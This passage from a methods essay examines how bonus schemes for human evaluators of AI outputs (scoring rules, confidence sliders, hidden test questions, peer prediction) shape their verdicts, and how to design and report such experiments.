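The switching points are still 62.5% and 87.5%, and the effort premium is $3. An evaluator who is 75% sure loses 25 cents on average by claiming certainty. If the employer gives the quadratic rule a share of 10%, the premium rises to $3.80, but the same exaggeration costs her only 5 cents.

With this table, evaluators first choose "correct" or "wrong" and then say how sure they are. The lowest level is 50%, and there is no "unsure" button. If the employer replaced the 50% row with an "unsure" button that paid the row's average of $6, evaluators would do best to stop using it once they were about 54% sure, well before 62.5%. Because evaluators always choose a side, researchers also don't have to decide whether "unsure" counts as acceptance or rejection. However, some evaluators who have no idea will choose "correct" out of habit, so researchers should report the verdicts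 given at 50% separately.

Sun and colleagues' lottery pays the same on average as this combined table if the prize is $8 on top of a guaranteed $1. An employer who is worried about risk aversion can therefore use the lottery and keep the full $3 premium, but evaluators have to understand and trust the random draw.

The next table compares the designs for one program, with payments between $1 and $9.

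| Design | Effort premium | Average pay for a guess | Effect of claiming certainty when 75% sure | What evaluators need to understand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original table | $4 | $5 | gains $3.50 | Five amounts |
| Plain bonus, confidence unpaid | $4 | $5 | none | Two amounts |
| Half plain bonus, half quadratic | $3 | $6 | loses $0.25 | Six amounts |
| The same as a lottery | $3 | $6 | loses $0.25 | A random draw |
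| Corrected quadratic table | $2 | $7 | loses $0.50 | Five amounts |

The plain bonus with unpaid confidence looks like the best default. It costs the least, gives the strongest reason to find the answer and is easy to explain. Researchers could consider the combined table when they need the confidence numbers themselves, for instance to weight votes, and suspect evaluators would otherwise click without thinking. Its reward for honesty is small, so it may not improve the labels much. Under either design, researchers still have to check calibration against gold labels.

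### What to tell evaluators

Employers also have to decide how much of the payment rule to explain. Two experiments in which people set their confidence with a slider show how instructions can go wrong.

Bhattacharya and colleagues showed 545 people transcripts of a television game in which three contestants claimed to be the same person. Participants picked the contestant they believed, then reported their confidence on a slider from 0 to 100. The bonus followed the quadratic rule, up to $1. As participants moved the slider, the screen showed how many cents they would earn if they were right and if they were wrong. The slider started at 50, where both amounts were 75 cents.

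Having participants choose first and rate their confidence afterwards is sensible, because it keeps the verdict separate from the confidence. But none of the three comprehension questions they had to pass to take part covered the payment for confidence. Stated confidence averaged about 62%, although only about 35% of first guesses were right. A person with these averages would lose about 7 cents by overstating her confidence on the transcript that the computer picked for payment. The slider's starting position of 50 may also have influenced people, because someone guessing at random among three contestants has a 33% chance of being right and would have to move the slider down to report her confidence honestly.

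One randomly picked transcript decided both the confidence bonus and a $3 bonus for the right answer. A cautious participant could hedge against missing the $3 by stating low confidence, which paid well if she was wrong. Employers can prevent this by picking a different item for each bonus.

Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, used a single slider to record both the answer and the confidence. In one task, participants placed a painting between "definitely" one art period and "definitely" another. Their score for each answer was its distance from the middle of the slider, from 0 to 1, made negative if they chose the wrong side. The bonus was 30% of their base pay multiplied by their average score, with no bonus if that average was below 0.3.

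According to the instructions, participants who were unsure did best by setting the slider to reflect their confidence. This was bad advice for anyone who wanted the bonus. Suppose a participant is 70% sure of every answer and right 70% of the time. If she honestly moves the slider 40% of the way towards the end, her average score is 0.4 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.16, and she earns no bonus. If she always moves it to the end, she averages 0.4 and earns a bonus of 12% of her base pay. This scoring is equivalent to the linear rule, and the cut-off gives participants another reason to exaggerate.

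An employer should therefore not tell evaluators that honesty pays best unless it does. Under the combined table, the instructions could read, "You will earn the most on average by choosing the level closest to your real chance of being right." If confidence ratings are unpaid, the instructions could read, "Your confidence ratings do not affect your pay or whether we hire you again." The promise about rehiring is for freelancers who hope for more work.

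Danz and colleagues found more false reports among students who saw the details of a proper scoring rule, so the payment table can go behind a link for evaluators who want it. Hiding it completely would be unfair to people who depend on the income. A short quiz should then test whether evaluators understood the advice, with questions such as "You are about 75% sure. Which level should you choose?"

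### Hidden test questions

All these bonuses need gold labels, which researchers often have for only a few outputs. They can hide those outputs among the others and pay bonuses only on them. Evaluators who can't tell which outputs count have a reason to take care with all of them. If one program in ten has a gold label, the researchers have to make the gaps between payments ten times larger to keep the same average incentive. A $3 premium per program becomes $30 per labeled program, so the evaluator's bonus depends more on chance.

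In their paper on golden questions, Liu and colleagues give two criteria for choosing the tests. The right answer should be certain, because a wrong answer to a disputed question doesn't show whether the evaluator was careless or disagreed. The tests should also have the same format as the ordinary questions and come from the same mix, so that evaluators treat both alike. They recommend a few dozen to a hundred tests. With fewer, evaluators may find ways to identify them.

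Researchers can find candidate questions by using a reward model to select the pairs of replies where it predicts people's preference with the highest confidence. For the 10% of pairs with the most confident predictions, the model matched the human labels more than 90% of the time on most of six datasets. Experts can then remove unsuitable questions.

Liu and colleagues tried the approach with 90 annotators on Prolific. Some tests were ordinary-looking questions chosen by the reward model. Others contained an explicit instruction such as "Please select the first option". Annotators who passed every test were more accurate on the remaining questions than those who failed at least one. This gap was larger for the ordinary-looking tests, so they were better at identifying careful annotators. Identifying careful annotators is different from making annotators more careful, although the researchers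 suggest that the tests did both.

When evaluators judge AI outputs, a test question can have a certain answer and still be hard for someone with three minutes to read. A reward model, however, is likely to pick questions that are easy for everyone, which would miss the persuasive wrong answers that researchers worry about most. Easy tests also distort reported confidence. If an evaluator knows that only clear-cut cases count towards her bonus, she should report her chance of being right on a clear-cut case, which is higher than her chance on a typical one. Drawing the test outputs at random and paying experts to label them is safer, though it costs more.

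The form of the bonus also matters, because a pass mark gives annotators a reason to do just enough to pass. The more precisely the tests measure their effort, the closer to the mark they can safely aim. In their companion paper on preference annotators, Liu and colleagues compare a pass mark with a bonus that rises steadily with the test score, calculating how much worse off the company is under each than if it could observe effort directly. Once there are many tests, quadrupling their number cuts this loss by about three quarters under the steady bonus, but only by a little more than half under the pass mark.

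Shah and Zhou (2014), in *Double or Nothing*, designed a bonus based on hidden test questions that encourages people to skip questions when they are unsure, the opposite of what Wen and colleagues wanted. If an employer wants answers only from people who are more than two thirds sure, the bonus for three hidden tests could start at 80 cents. Each right answer multiplies it by 1.5, a skipped question leaves it unchanged, and a single wrong answer reduces it to zero. Three right answers therefore earn $2.70. Answering raises the expected bonus only if 1.5 times the chance of being right is greater than 1, which means a chance above two thirds. A person who guesses on three two-option questions earns 34 cents on average, less than the 80 cents she would get by skipping them all.

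Shah and Zhou prove that this is the only bonus that makes people skip at the right point and also pays the minimum to anyone whose attempted answers are all wrong. They extend the bonus to several confidence levels. In trials on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk, with over 900 pairings of workers and tasks, the error rate often fell by half or more at the same or lower cost. Part of any such drop comes from people skipping answers they doubt, so a lower error rate doesn't mean they knew more. Losing everything over one mistake is also harsh, and risk-averse evaluators would skip too often.

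### Paying for agreement with other evaluators

Without gold labels, an employer can compare evaluators with each other. Economists call such schemes *peer prediction*. The simplest version pays two evaluators whenever they give the same verdict, so they can earn the full bonus by marking everything "correct" without reading it. *Peer Truth Serum* (2017) explains that this behavior can persist because anyone who departs from the common answer matches no one and earns nothing.

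A better scheme subtracts the agreement that would occur anyway. For each output, it pays $1 if the two evaluators' verdicts match and deducts $1 if the first evaluator's verdict matches the second's on a different output. Two people who mark everything "correct" match in both comparisons, so they earn nothing. Suppose instead that half of the outputs are correct and that each evaluator is right 70% of the time, independently of the other. They agree on 58% of shared outputs and 50% of unrelated pairs, so each earns an average of 8 cents per output. If both are always right, each earns 50 cents. *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* (2022) proves that in a scheme of this kind with two possible answers, uninformative answers earn zero but can still be an equilibrium, meaning that no one gains by departing from them alone.

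The proof assumes that each person has only one piece of information to report, but real outputs have many features that people could coordinate on. Suppose two evaluators run no tests and mark long programs "correct" and short ones "wrong". If half of the programs are long, they agree every time on shared programs and half the time on unrelated ones, so they earn 50 cents per program, as much as two evaluators who are always right.

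*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes an experiment that Gao and colleagues ran on Mechanical Turk, in which people played many rounds of a simple peer-prediction game and could see what they might earn. The players quickly settled on untruthful answers that paid more than the truth. People whose pay didn't depend on their answers reported more truthfully.

*Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) gives two reasons for caution about this result. Participants only had to report a signal they had been shown, so there was little effort to reward. They also heard only about the payoffs, while a real employer would encourage them to tell the truth. The paper adds that no equilibrium in Dasgupta and Ghosh's mechanism pays more than truth-telling, though an untruthful equilibrium pays as much.

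A more basic weakness of peer prediction for research on misleading AI is that two evaluators fooled by the same persuasive argument will agree and earn the bonus. An evaluator who sees through the argument but expects her colleague to fall for it can expect to earn more by calling the output correct. To maximize her bonus, she would base her stated confidence on what she thinks her colleague will say, which may be far from what she believes about the output. Peer prediction may be useful for opinions that have no right answer, but for judging correctness, a small set of expert labels is a better use of money.

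### An experiment with two bonuses and two models

To measure how much a bonus distorts a comparison between two models, researchers could randomly assign each evaluator to one of two bonuses and have everyone judge the same outputs from both models.

The original programming table and a plain bonus would make a good comparison. Both groups would see the same five options. The plain-bonus group would earn $9 for a right verdict and $1 for a wrong one at either confidence level, and $5 for "unsure". For someone who maximises her average pay, the effort premium is $4 and a guess earns $5 on average under both bonuses. The bonuses differ in the reward for claiming certainty and the penalty for choosing "unsure".

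Researchers can keep Wen and colleagues' safeguards by showing each evaluator a question only once and hiding which model wrote the output. Another evaluator in the same group would judge the other model's output for that question. Researchers should include both correct and wrong outputs, because otherwise evaluators may learn to reject everything.

The following results are invented. They give the average confidence evaluators state that a wrong program is correct.

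| Bonus | Model A | Model B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original table | 36% | 56% | 20 points |
| Plain bonus | 38% | 50% | 12 points |

If the bonus didn't affect the comparison, the two numbers in the last column would be the same, apart from chance. Here model B looks 8 points more misleading, relative to A, under the original table than under the plain bonus. Statisticians call this difference between differences an *interaction*. The same model is more convincing under both bonuses, so only a claim about the size of the gap would be in doubt.

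Researchers should run the same test on the false positive rate and on the share of wrong programs that evaluators accept with 100% confidence, since a bonus could affect one and not the other. They should also compare accuracy and time spent between the two groups, in case the bonuses led to different amounts of effort.

Detecting an interaction between bonus and model takes many evaluators. Suppose each evaluator judges 20 programs from each model, and the gap between an evaluator's average confidence in the two models has a standard deviation of 15 points across evaluators. Researchers would then need about 55 evaluators per bonus for an 80% chance of detecting an 8-point interaction. With ten evaluators in total, as in Wen and colleagues' programming task, they could reliably detect only interactions of about 27 points or more.

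Bonuses for 110 evaluators judging 40 programs each would total as much as $29,000 if the evaluators were right 69% of the time. Reading questions take three minutes instead of ten, and with payments a third as large, the same design would cost under $10,000. Reading questions are therefore a sensible place to start, although programmers might react differently.

Before collecting data, researchers should decide how large an interaction would have to be to matter, say 5 points. They can call the comparison safe only if the confidence interval for the interaction lies entirely within that margin, in this case between −5 and 5 points. A result that isn't statistically significant would not be enough to show that the bonus is harmless.

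### What to publish

Readers can work out what a bonus rewarded only if they have the full payment table, showing the amount for every option when the evaluator is right and when she is wrong. Researchers should also state the base pay, any cap on the total, whether they paid for every judgement or only a random few, and whether evaluators could judge more outputs by working faster.

The exact instructions matter as much as the bonus amounts. A screenshot can show whether the payments appeared beside the buttons, where a slider started and what evaluators read about honesty. Researchers should also include the comprehension questions and say when evaluators learned whether they had been right.

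If evaluators could answer "unsure", researchers should report what that answer paid and how they counted it in the analysis. They can report the false positive rate with "unsure" answers counted as rejections, counted as acceptances, and left out. They should also say if the ranking of the models changes between these versions.

Researchers should publish the raw confidence counts, separately for correct and wrong outputs. With two models and five confidence options, this takes only 20 numbers. A file with one row per judgement is better still. Each row should give the question, the model, the bonus, the label, the gold label, the time taken and an anonymous code for the evaluator, so that others can check whether a few people account for most of the 75% labels.
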